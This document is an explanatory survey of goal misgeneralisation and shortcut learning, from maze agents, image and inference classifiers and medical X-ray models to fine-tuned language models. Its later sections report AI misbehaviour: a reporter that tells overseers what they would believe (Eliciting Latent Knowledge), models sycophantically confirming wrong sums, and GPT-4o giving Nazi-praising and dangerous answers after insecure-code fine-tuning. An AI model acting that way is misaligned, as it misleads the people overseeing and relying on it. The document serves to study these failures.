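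The explanation is that the agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a high value in both the red and green grids. An agent can therefore find a yellow line with either of those two grids alone. A green line doesn't show up in the red grid, so an agent that relies on that grid goes to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the green grid can detect both objects and may then go by shape. To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek used each agent's choice between a red and a green line to predict its choice between a red line and a yellow gem. These predictions accounted for a little over half of the variation between agents (R² = 0.56).

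Many of the agents that the experimenters described as preferring colour over shape would be better described as going to whatever is bright in the green channel. Nothing in the task favoured one channel over the other, and the seed could change which one an agent used. An experiment that makes two rules compete can't reveal a third rule that nobody has thought of, although odd results with other test objects may hint at one. Seeds occasionally produced stranger results. Of 512 agents that learned to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

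Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference. Their agents learned to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and in tests shape usually mattered more than colour. The disagreement isn't surprising, given the effect of the colour channels in the earlier maze and the fact that the objects, colours and mazes differed from those of Langosco and colleagues.

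Their larger contribution was to test many pairs of objects. They trained 108 agents and put each one in 276 kinds of maze, each with a different pair of objects, for 100 runs per pair. They then gave every object a score for each agent and modelled the agent's choices as

P(A before B) = σ(score(A) − score(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had never required the agents to choose between two goals, so they could have behaved erratically. Instead, a short list of numbers predicted most of their choices, which is good evidence of a consistent unintended target.

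Most of these agents trained in two stages, with a different goal object in each. Features of the first object kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second object didn't share them. When the two objects shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second object's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have. Reversing the stages could therefore change what an agent pursued in the end. Brown and Young point out that developers also train large language models in stages, but the paper's evidence comes only from small mazes.

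### How many exceptions an agent needs to see

A small share of exceptions may not be enough to fix the problem, even though the 2% result makes it look easy. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why. Suppose an agent trains on 1,000 mazes, and the cheese is in the top left corner in all but ten. An agent that always goes to that corner gets 99% of the available reward. Training never finds a perfect agent, and if it stops within 1% of the best possible score, it may well stop at this one.

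Their first theorem generalises the example. Let α be the share of training levels in which the two goals conflict, and let ε be how far below the best possible average score training may stop. If α is no larger than ε, then training could return an agent that pursues the unintended goal wherever it's deployed. The theorem guarantees only that such an agent exists, and whether training returns it depends on inductive bias.

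The remedy they study replaces the average score with regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible result in a level θ:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

V is the expected reward, π is the agent's policy, and the maximum is over all policies π′. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains to keep this worst-case regret small. In the example, the adversary would pick only the ten mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the corner-seeking agent gets no reward. A second theorem shows that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is within ε of the best score on any mix of these levels.

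In two of three grid mazes, ordinary training on a random mix of levels produced agents that misgeneralised until about 10% of the levels separated the goals. In the third maze, 1% was enough. The share needed therefore depends heavily on the task, and the 2% from CoinRun isn't a general rule. The regret-based methods mostly did better. In the maze with cheese in the corner, all of them trained agents to pursue the intended goal when 1% of the levels separated it from the corner, and some did so with fewer.

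Regret-based methods can also fail when they underestimate regret. In practice, nobody knows the best possible result for a level, so the program estimates it from the best result the agent has achieved there. In a task with keys and chests, the agent rarely achieved a good result by chance in the levels that mattered, so its regret there looked small, and the most flexible regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. When a separate program calculated the best result exactly, that method worked in all three mazes at every share above zero that the researchers tested, down to one level in 100,000.

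Regret can only direct training towards situations that a person or program can generate. When no training level separated the goals, the method failed unless its level-editing procedure could create one that did. The method also needs a correct reward in those rare levels. For the cow detector, the equivalent would be a source of pictures that includes at least a few correctly labelled pictures of cows on sand.

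### Colours, textures and shared words

The classic experiments on classifiers date from 2018 and 2019. In one of them, *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) used a modified set of handwritten digits called Colored MNIST. The digits 0 to 4 were labelled 0 and the digits 5 to 9 were labelled 1, but the researchers then flipped a random quarter of the labels. They also coloured each digit red or green. The colour matched the label in 80% of one training set, 90% of another and only 10% of the test set.

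A network trained in the ordinary way got 87.4% of the training images right and 17.1% of the test images. Guessing would have scored 50%, and a rule that used only colour would have scored 10%, so the network had learned mainly to go by colour. But the rules in this experiment didn't fit the data equally well. Colour predicted the training labels 85% of the time on average, and the digit only 75%. In the terms used earlier, this is a structural failure and not underspecification, because the network was right to rely on colour given the data it had. (It even beat the 85%, which it could only do by memorising some of the exceptions.)

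Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made shape and texture conflict in more natural pictures. They combined objects and textures that four ImageNet networks had all classified correctly, for example by giving a cat the skin of an elephant. They showed the 1,280 resulting pictures to the networks and to people, who had to choose one of 16 categories. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time, ResNet-50's 22.1%, and the other three networks' between 17.2% and 42.9%.

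The experiment measures agreement with two rules rather than accuracy because a cat with elephant skin has no correct label. The researchers told participants that there was no right or wrong answer. Shape is the intended rule only in the sense that people use it. Many answers matched neither the shape nor the texture, and the percentages exclude these, so they show only how the remaining answers were split between the two.

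The clearest case of accuracy below chance comes from natural language inference, where a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the first implies the second. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that models used three crude rules, all of which work on most examples in MNLI, a standard training set.

| Rule: answer "implied" if the hypothesis is ... | Premise | Hypothesis that the rule wrongly accepts |
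|---|---|---|
| made of words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. |
| an unbroken stretch of the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. |
| a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. |

The HANS test set contains 30,000 examples generated from templates. The crude rules give the right answer in half of them and the wrong answer in the other half. Four models trained on MNLI scored almost perfectly on the first half but mostly below 10% on the second, where guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, then one of the best language models, scored 0% on examples where the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object.

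Two findings support the view that these models followed the wrong rule and didn't just find the sentences hard. Untrained people recruited online also found HANS difficult, scoring 76%, but they did about equally well on both halves (75% and 77%). BERT also had some of the relevant ability, since earlier tests had found it good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the examples in MNLI hadn't made clear how to apply this knowledge to inference. BERT therefore comes close to meeting Shah and colleagues' condition that the model be capable of the intended task.

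These systems are long out of date, and better models now largely handle some conflicts of this kind correctly. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 language models on syllogisms, which can be valid with an absurd conclusion or invalid with a plausible one. It scored each answer against both validity and believability. Six models matched validity more than 95% of the time. One of them, GPT-OSS-20B, matched validity in 99.5% of cases and believability in 51.6%, which is close to chance. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, matched believability more often than validity by 14.5 percentage points.

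Small models can still do badly on HANS itself. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports an accuracy of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B. This figure doesn't show why, because a model would score about 50% overall either by guessing or by always following the crude rules. Distinguishing these two explanations would require separate scores for the half of HANS where the rules give the right answer and the half where they give the wrong one.

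*Shortcuts or Memorisation?* (2026) tests larger models by deleting words. Without its nouns, an MNLI example should often be impossible to judge, so a model that still does well must be using other clues. RoBERTa, an older model fine-tuned on MNLI, kept 72% of its advantage over chance, compared with 56% for GPT-4o, 49% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 36% for Mistral Large 3. But on RTE, another inference test, RoBERTa kept only 19%, less than GPT-4o (48%) and DeepSeek-V4-Pro (37%), so the newer models don't always rely less on leftover clues. Some of those clues may be legitimate, since a sentence without nouns still has some meaning, and a model may have memorised examples from a public test.

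### Where in a network the shortcut arises

These experiments measure only a model's answers. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, investigated which layers are responsible for a network's reliance on shortcuts. They planted shortcuts in three sets of images, for example by putting birds on backgrounds that matched their class. They trained one version of each network on these skewed images and another on clean ones, in which the background did not predict the class. When 127 of every 128 training images had the shortcut, a ResNet-18 got 18.2% of clean bird images wrong, compared with 2.1% after clean training.

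They then trained mixed networks, in which some blocks of layers learned from clean pictures and the rest from skewed ones. No single block explained all the extra errors. The earlier layers contributed mostly by encoding the shortcut, and the later ones by losing information about the feature that really identifies the object. The last block contributed most to this loss of information. When it alone learned from clean pictures, 67% to 88% of the extra errors disappeared, depending on the dataset and the type of network.

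Of the two cow detectors described earlier, one has no features for cows, and the other represents cows but gives more weight to grass. The networks in this experiment were mostly like the second, since their earlier layers still carried most of the information that a better last block needed. They had all been trained on ordinary photographs first, which probably helped. The result doesn't show that a few examples would have been enough to correct them, because the last block was trained on as many clean pictures as a network trained entirely on clean data.

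In the reverse mixture, the last block learned from skewed pictures and all the earlier layers learned from clean ones. The last block then picked up almost none of the shortcut, both on the birds and on small pictures with a digit stamped in the corner. A shortcut in the data is therefore less of a problem for a network whose features already suit the intended task. However, the results varied so much between datasets and architectures that Tsoy and Konstantinov doubt any one repair aimed at particular layers would work in general.

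### When the supervisor can be wrong

In all of these experiments, people know the right answer even when the model gets it wrong. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a harder case. An AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of cameras and machinery. One network, the predictor, learns to predict what the cameras will show. Another, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train the reporter on cases where they can tell the answer from the footage.

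At least two reporters would fit this training perfectly. The direct translator gives the answer that the predictor's internal state supports. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. The two agree as long as people judge the footage correctly. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera, the predictor may represent the theft, in which case the direct translator would report it. The human simulator would answer that the diamond is safe.

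The human simulator's rule is an unintended target, like the grass rule, but labelled counterexamples can't correct it because people would mislabel the very examples that separate the two reporters. If some of these mistakes get into the training data, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator, and more data of the same kind makes the problem worse. That case counts as misspecification because the labels are wrong.

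The vault is a thought experiment. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) found a way to study a similar problem in practice, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. A weak model plays the part of the fallible person. It labels a set of examples, mistakes included, and a stronger model trains on those labels. The researchers know the true answers, so they can check whether the strong model has learned the truth or the weak model's opinions. They report the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovers:

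(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on true labels − weak model).

Suppose the weak model is right 70% of the time, and the strong model would reach 90% if trained on true labels. If the strong model gets 80% when trained on the weak model's labels, it has recovered half the gap. If it imitated the weak model perfectly, it would get 70% and recover none of the gap.

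Burns and colleagues found that strong models consistently did better than their weak supervisors, but usually much worse than when trained on true labels. On language tasks, results improved when the researchers changed the loss function to encourage the strong model to be confident in its own answers, even where these contradicted the supervisor's labels. With this change, GPT-4 trained on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5.

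This is encouraging, but it matters what kind of mistakes the supervisor makes. If they are scattered, a strong model can't learn to predict them, and it may learn the truth because nothing else fits the labels as well. If they are systematic, it can learn the rule "what the supervisor would say" instead. Burns and colleagues warn that future models may be very good at predicting human errors, which would make imitation easier for them than it was for the models in these experiments.

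A follow-up, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026), examined the strong model's remaining errors on a task where the models judged which of two replies people would prefer. It counted the errors that the strong model made confidently while the weak model was unsure. The paper calls these "blind-spot deception", but the measure involves only confidence scores and doesn't test for an intent to deceive.

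Osooli and colleagues combined four training methods with two datasets. Across these eight settings, such cases made up 0.2% to 45.7% of the strong model's errors. The share was higher where the strong model's confidence varied more, with a rank correlation of 0.93, or 0.89 without the most extreme setting. Eight settings is a small sample, and they treat the result as exploratory.

A confident error where the supervisor was uncertain may come from a rule of the strong model's own, or it may exaggerate the supervisor's slight preference. The weak model had to choose one reply in every pair, so even a slight preference became a definite label, and the strong model received no information about how uncertain that label was. The count can't distinguish between these explanations, but it does show that a supervisor's uncertainty can be lost in training, which average accuracy would not reveal.

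### What restored the intended rule

The most reliable fix in these studies was to change the data so that the unintended rule stopped working. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which removed the original texture and mostly kept the shape. When shape and texture conflicted, a ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose by shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 60.2%, compared with 76.1% for a network trained on ordinary photographs. Training on both kinds of picture and then fine-tuning on ordinary ones raised that accuracy to 76.7%.

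McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples like those in HANS to MNLI, which made it about 8% larger. Most of the models then did very well on HANS. To test whether the models had only memorised the templates, McCoy and colleagues left some types of sentence out of the added data and tested the models on those. BERT handled some of the missing types correctly. But when the added data included only passive sentences that did not imply the hypothesis, BERT got 0% on passive sentences that did imply it. It had probably learned a new shortcut from the added data, that a passive premise means "not implied".

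Arjovsky and colleagues tried to get the digit rule without changing the images. Their method uses the fact that colour was more reliable in one training set than in the other. It adds a penalty for each training set e:

penalty = (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)².

Φ is the network's output, R_e is its average loss on set e, and w is a multiplier that makes every answer more or less confident. The penalty is zero if no small change in confidence would reduce the loss on that set. A network that relies on colour minimises its loss with log-odds of about 1.4 in the set where colour is right 80% of the time, and about 2.2 in the set where it is right 90% of the time. It incurs a penalty because no single level of confidence minimises the loss on both. The digit is right 75% of the time in both sets, so a network that relies on it minimises the loss on both with log-odds of about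 1.1.

| Training method | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Training with the invariance penalty | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on grey images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible digit rule | 75% | 75% |

The penalty recovered most of the performance of a network without access to colour. But it requires at least two sets of data in which the shortcut differs in strength, and splitting one set at random doesn't create them. If every cow on every farm stood on grass, the penalty couldn't discourage the network from relying on grass. The penalty also favours whatever feature is stable, which may not be the one people want. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) reversed the roles, so that colour was the stable feature and the digit was not. The penalty's failures were most visible in that version, which suggests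 that the original success depended partly on the details of the task.

In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a network with several outputs that must all fit the labelled data but give different answers on unlabelled inputs from the new setting. A person then labels a few of those inputs and keeps the output that best matches the labels. For the cow detector, the engineers would add unlabelled photographs of beaches and empty meadows. One output might learn to detect grass and another to detect cows, and a single labelled photograph of a cow on sand would be enough to choose between them.

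This needs far fewer labels than ordinary retraining, but the outputs may disagree about something irrelevant, such as the brightness of the picture. It also requires a person who can label the deciding examples, which people can't do in the case of the stolen diamond. *CoinRun* tested a method called ACE under a similar restriction, in which the agent never received a reward in levels with the coin elsewhere. The resulting agent turned back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

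### How often the failure happens

These figures don't estimate how often models fail in this way, because the experimenters chose pairs of rules that they expected to cause trouble and decided how strongly the data would favour the wrong one. In the bird experiment, reducing the share of skewed training pictures from 127 in 128 to 15 in 16 cut ResNet-18's error rate on clean pictures from 18.2% to 8.5%. In Colored MNIST, colour indicated the wrong label for 90% of the test images. If it had done so for only 20%, a network that relied on colour would have scored 80% and beaten the best possible digit rule.

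McCoy and colleagues found that 261 of the 392,702 examples in MNLI contradict the word-overlap rule. A model that got every such example wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy on test data with the same mix. BERT could therefore score 84% on MNLI and 0% on the HANS sentences with the subject and object swapped.

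## Cases from medical imaging and other applied systems

In those experiments, researchers created the conflict between the two rules on purpose. Medical researchers have found similar faults where nobody intended such a conflict, mostly in programs that read chest X-rays or photographs of skin. Shah and colleagues reinterpret several of these cases as goal misgeneralisation, and they list "detect rulers", "detect hospital" and "detect snow" among the unintended goals. But a ruler can make a model more likely to answer "malignant" even if the model does more than detect rulers, so each case needs checking.

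### The husky classifier

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies and, as Shah and colleagues note, deliberately chose wolf pictures that all had snow in them. The classifier then labeled pictures with snow "wolf" and pictures without snow "husky", regardless of what else they showed.

Retellings can omit this detail. The trade publication HealthExec mentions only that the training pictures showed wolves in snow more often than huskies, which makes the pattern seem accidental. The case belongs with the controlled experiments because it shows that a classifier can rely entirely on the background, but isn't evidence that this happens without being planned.

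### Ink and rulers on skin photographs

Doctors sometimes mark a suspicious mole with violet ink. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tests whether the ink affects a melanoma classifier already approved as a medical device in Europe. The researchers photographed the same 130 lesions with and without ink, then cropped the marked photographs to remove the ink.

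The table gives their percentages as counts. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen melanoma gets a higher score than a randomly chosen benign mole, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Photographs | Melanomas flagged (of 23) | Benign moles flagged (of 107) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ink | 22 | 17 | 0.969 |
| Ink | 23 | 58 | 0.922 |
| Ink cropped out | 23 | 3 | 0.993 |

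The ink more than tripled the number of false alarms on identical lesions, which is good evidence that it caused the increase. The classifier was still judging the lesion, but the ink raised its melanoma score. It ranked a marked melanoma above a marked mole 92% of the time, whereas a simple ink detector would have given every marked lesion the same answer. Over the 260 photographs with and without ink, the correct diagnosis predicts 184 of the classifier's answers, while the rule "answer 'melanoma' when there is ink" predicts 172. The researchers suggest that melanomas in the training images may have had ink marks more often.

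According to Shah and colleagues, *Automated Classification of Skin Lesions* (Narla, Kuprel and colleagues, 2018) noted that its algorithm was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler. Physics World makes the stronger claim that a skin-cancer network was actually detecting the ruler.

In *Association between different scale bars in dermoscopic images and diagnostic performance*, Winkler, Sies and colleagues (2021) digitally added scale bars from six manufacturers to images of 130 lesions (107 benign moles and 23 melanomas). Without a bar, a market-approved classifier correctly identified 87.9% of the moles as benign. Four of the bars reduced this to between 0% and 43.9%, so with at least one bar it flagged every benign mole. With one bar the AUC fell to 0.520, so the classifier's scores barely distinguished melanomas from benign moles.

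Of the unplanned medical cases, this one comes closest to a single feature determining the output. The classifier must have been responding to something more specific about certain bars than their resemblance to rulers, because the other two bars made no significant difference. The added bars may have disrupted the classifier because they were unfamiliar, rather than because it had learned to associate them with melanoma. Counting how often such bars appeared beside melanomas and moles in the training images would help settle this.

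### Pneumonia and the hospital of origin

For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues trained networks on chest X-rays from two American institutions, Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center. In the data, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH ones. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, gave an AUC of 0.861.

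A network trained on both sets scored 0.931 on new pictures from the two hospitals combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai pictures alone and 0.733 on NIH pictures alone. Knowing the hospital can't help rank pictures that all come from the same one, so the two lower scores better measure how well the network recognised pneumonia. They also show that it wasn't only detecting the hospital, since a network that did only that would have scored about 0.5 on each.

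The network scored 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, well below the 0.931 it scored on X-rays from the two hospitals it was trained on. But networks trained on just one of those hospitals scored 0.725 and 0.756 in Indiana, so training on both hospitals' X-rays didn't obviously make the network worse there. All three Indiana figures are rough, because only 39 of the X-rays showed pneumonia. The clearest harm was to the evaluation, since a hospital that relied on the 0.931 would have expected far too much of the network.

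Zech and colleagues then varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC on both hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

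As the gap between the two hospitals' rates grew, the networks did better on images from those hospitals but no better on images from Indiana. This is stronger evidence than a drop in accuracy at a new hospital, which could have many causes, because the researchers directly changed the suspected cause. The problem is structural in the sense used earlier, because networks trained on such data score better if they use the hospital as a clue.

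A separate network trained to identify the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Removing the token would not have hidden the hospital, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough for the network to identify it with at least 95% certainty.

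Another network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from its emergency department without error. The two departments turned out to use scanners from different manufacturers. However, a feature that is easy to detect isn't necessarily useful for predicting pneumonia. Pneumonia rates were 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department, and ranking these images by department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51.

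Models have also identified which hospital submitted a slide of cancer tissue, partly from its staining (Medical Xpress, 2021). If one hospital's patients tended to have a worse prognosis, a model could link that hospital's staining to bad outcomes and ignore the tumour.

In an extreme case, Dartmouth researchers trained a model to predict from knee X-rays whether people drank beer or ate beans. Ocean State Media reported that the model was often right but drew on race, gender, the city and the type of scanner. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show that the answer is visible in the knee. On Dartmouth Health's website, a researcher warns against calling the model's behavior "cheating" because the word "anthropomorphizes the technology".

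### COVID-19 and the source of the picture

In early COVID-19 datasets, the source of an X-ray often predicted the diagnosis perfectly, rather than only partly as in the pneumonia data, because all the positive X-rays came from one source and all the negative ones from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this design, with 408 positive X-rays collected mainly from scientific publications and websites, and negative ones from the NIH. Networks trained on this data lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, in Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia X-rays also did badly on X-rays from other sources, although both their positives and their negatives came from that region.

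To find out which features mattered, the researchers swapped the left or right marker between a COVID-19-positive and a COVID-19-negative X-ray, and swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as a control. In the negative image, the new marker raised the model's log-odds of COVID-19 by 13.85, which multiplies the odds by about a million. In the positive image, the swap lowered the log-odds by 5.63. Moving the shoulders in a negative X-ray up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, raised the log-odds by 6.57. Nearly all the random changes had smaller effects. These figures come from individual images, so they show that the features could have a very large influence, but not how large it usually was.

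DeGrave and colleagues also considered other explanations for the poor results elsewhere. Simpler models had the same problem. Results were also poor when the Valencia positives included only images in which a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19, which makes it less likely that the disease was simply harder to see there.

They warn that testing at another hospital can miss a shortcut that works there too. In both datasets, positive and negative patients were positioned differently, so some of the performance that remained in Valencia may also have come from cues outside the lungs. Zech and colleagues point out that doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube. It might do well at many hospitals but miss patients who have just arrived in the emergency department and don't have a tube yet.

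Removing the known clues may not stop a model from relying on others. In *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, the researchers reduced age differences between the COVID-19 and pneumonia groups, avoided low-resolution images and cropped the pictures to the lungs, but the networks still used clues specific to the source of the data to distinguish the groups.

### Do these cases fit goal misgeneralisation?

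Shah and colleagues' definition requires a model to be capable of the intended task but to perform some other task well instead. The skin and pneumonia models meet the first requirement fairly well, because they could still rank patients by disease when the suspected clue was the same for everyone. They meet the second less well, because too few of their answers match what a model detecting ink or detecting the hospital would give.

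These models are better described as combining real evidence of disease with irrelevant clues than as pursuing a compound goal, such as "detect melanoma or ink". That rule still predicts only 193 of the classifier's 260 answers, and adding more clues until it fits would bring back the problem that every function is competent at computing itself. The COVID-19 networks probably relied more heavily on irrelevant clues, but on several at once, including markers, picture edges and posture.

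Shah and colleagues also include an attempt to identify criminals from photographs of their faces. Critics suggested that the non-criminals in the data were smiling and the criminals frowning, in which case the unintended goal would be "detect smiles". This explanation is plausible, but it is a guess about the dataset rather than a test of the model. Of the four image classifiers Shah and colleagues list, only one clearly follows its suspected rule, and it was built to fail. They write more cautiously in the text than in the table, saying only that "one can interpret" the cases this way.

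### The limits of saliency maps and subgroup scores

Researchers often infer a model's rule from a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to the answer. DeGrave and colleagues used a method called expected gradients, which gives pixel i of picture x the value

φᵢ(x) = E[(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ].

Here f is the model's output, x′ is a randomly chosen comparison image, and α is a random number between 0 and 1. The method blends the comparison image into the real one and averages how much each pixel's change affects the output across the blends.

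This formula can assign a large value to a pixel even when the answer doesn't depend on it. In the earlier two-feature example, it attributes 10% of the maximum-margin rule's output to the core feature and 90% to the shortcut if the comparison examples average zero, yet every answer is still correct when the shortcut is removed.

A map also shows where a clue is without identifying it. If it highlights the lungs, the network may be responding to disease or to the grain of a particular scanner's images. MIT's *AI and Race* describes models that predicted patients' race from medical images. The researchers suspected that the models were using bone density, which shows up as brightness, so they clipped the brightness range. The models still reached an AUC of 0.94 to 0.96, apparently by using features from all over the image. Highlighting a region could not have identified those features. The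 edited X-rays and the varied pneumonia rates are therefore better evidence than maps alone.

Subgroup scores compare a model's accuracy across groups of patients, such as men and women. A low score shows which group the model serves badly, but not why. Koebler, Kuhn and colleagues (2025) point out in *LVLM-Aided Alignment of Task-Specific Vision Models* that methods for evening out these scores do not take into account which features the model uses.

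The scores also cover only the groups that someone thought to record. In *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance*, Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) note that the groups that mattered for COVID-19 changed as new variants and vaccines arrived. They also study training that minimises the error of the worst-served known group. They prove that there is always at least one group for which, if it is left out, either this training is no better than ordinary training for the worst-served remaining group, or some optimal solution for the remaining groups is worse than ordinary training for the omitted one.

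### Recent models, and how common the problem is

The problem persists in small medical models. Koebler and colleagues describe a network that learned to judge the condition of a knee from a hospital tag in the corner of the X-ray. Gourabathina and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on intensive-care records, and its accuracy was 80.0% on average but 72.1% for the worst-served group. That gap could come from a shortcut, from having too few examples of some patients, or from cases that are harder to predict. Their correction, which doesn't require knowing the groups, raised accuracy for the worst-served group by 6.1 percentage points. In *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues still describe the robustness of skin-cancer networks to subtle variations between images as uncertain.

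These results don't show whether medical foundation models, which are large models pre-trained on broad medical data and adapted to many tasks, would make the same error. Pre-training on data from many hospitals could weaken the link between any one hospital and a disease. But a larger model might be better at recognising hospitals, and adapting it to data from two hospitals with very different disease rates would again reward it for using the hospital to predict disease. The pneumonia experiment could be repeated on such a model with little change.

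Case reports show that these failures occur without anyone planning them, even in products already on the market. They can't show how often, because researchers are more likely to investigate and publish a surprising failure than a check that finds no problem. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* summarises a systematic review by Roberts and colleagues, which found that the COVID-19 imaging models it covered were not fit for clinical use because of flawed methods and biases. The review covered a whole group of models, but the faults it found were not limited to shortcuts, and many of the models shared the same flawed kind of dataset. Estimating how often these failures occur would require applying the same tests to a representative sample of medical systems and publishing every result.

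### When the label is the wrong measure

In all these cases, the designers wanted the model to predict the disease, and the labels recorded it more or less correctly. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found a different fault in a commercial program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. The program was meant to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

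The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted-cost score, even though the program predicted costs well for both groups. Removing this disparity would have raised the proportion of patients selected for extra help who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

This is misspecification, and it did not depend on unfamiliar inputs. Even if the program had predicted cost perfectly, it would have missed many of the patients who most needed care, and training it on data from more hospitals with the same spending pattern would not have helped. The program needed a different label, such as a direct measure of illness. The pneumonia networks could have kept their labels if the disease had been less strongly correlated with the hospital in the training data.

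## Language models fine-tuned on narrow examples

A program that reads chest X-rays only has to handle chest X-rays, but a language model can receive any text request. Fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand examples of one kind doesn't determine how it should answer almost all other requests. Developers rely on the model to generalize sensibly from these examples, but it sometimes generalizes in ways nobody intended.

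### Ten dialogues and twenty sums

A language model can follow the wrong rule after seeing narrow examples even if its parameters don't change. Shah and colleagues put ten sample dialogues in Gopher's prompt, followed by a request to evaluate 6 + 2. Gopher responded, "What's 6?" The dialogues fit the intended rule of asking for every unknown value, but they also fit the rule of always asking at least one question. The prompt also included the instruction to give the value once all the variables were known. After the user answered the unnecessary question, Gopher correctly gave the sum as 8, so it was able to do the addition. Gopher is very old by now, so the case illustrates the form of the error but is not a guide to current models.

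Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, produced a similar failure by fine-tuning open models on about twenty examples. In each example, a user proposes a correct answer to a greatest common divisor problem and the model confirms it. When the user in a test problem proposed a wrong answer, such as 8 for the greatest common divisor of 48 and 18 (the correct answer is 6), the fine-tuned models still tended to agree, a fault known as sycophancy.

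Every label in that training set was correct. The examples fit both "check the answer and confirm it if it is right" and "confirm the answer", because none of the sums contained a mistake. A set of farm photographs with no cow on sand similarly lacks the examples needed to separate the cow from its background. Africa and Mani left out the runs in which fine-tuning didn't produce the fault, so their results don't show how often twenty examples are enough.

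### The insecure-code experiment

Emergent misalignment is harder to classify. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, and *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI chat model, on requests for Python code paired with answers that contained security flaws. The users hadn't asked for flaws, and the answers didn't mention them. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. About 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. When the researchers reworded the questions to resemble a coding task, the figure rose to 65%.

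Two control datasets help narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure answers but changed the requests to ask for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. Neither made the model broadly misaligned in the original tests. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seemed to occur only when the user didn't want insecure code.

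Dubiński and colleagues later found some misalignment in the teaching control. They trained a newer model, GPT-4.1, on the same data and put the test questions inside a request for class materials. On average, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

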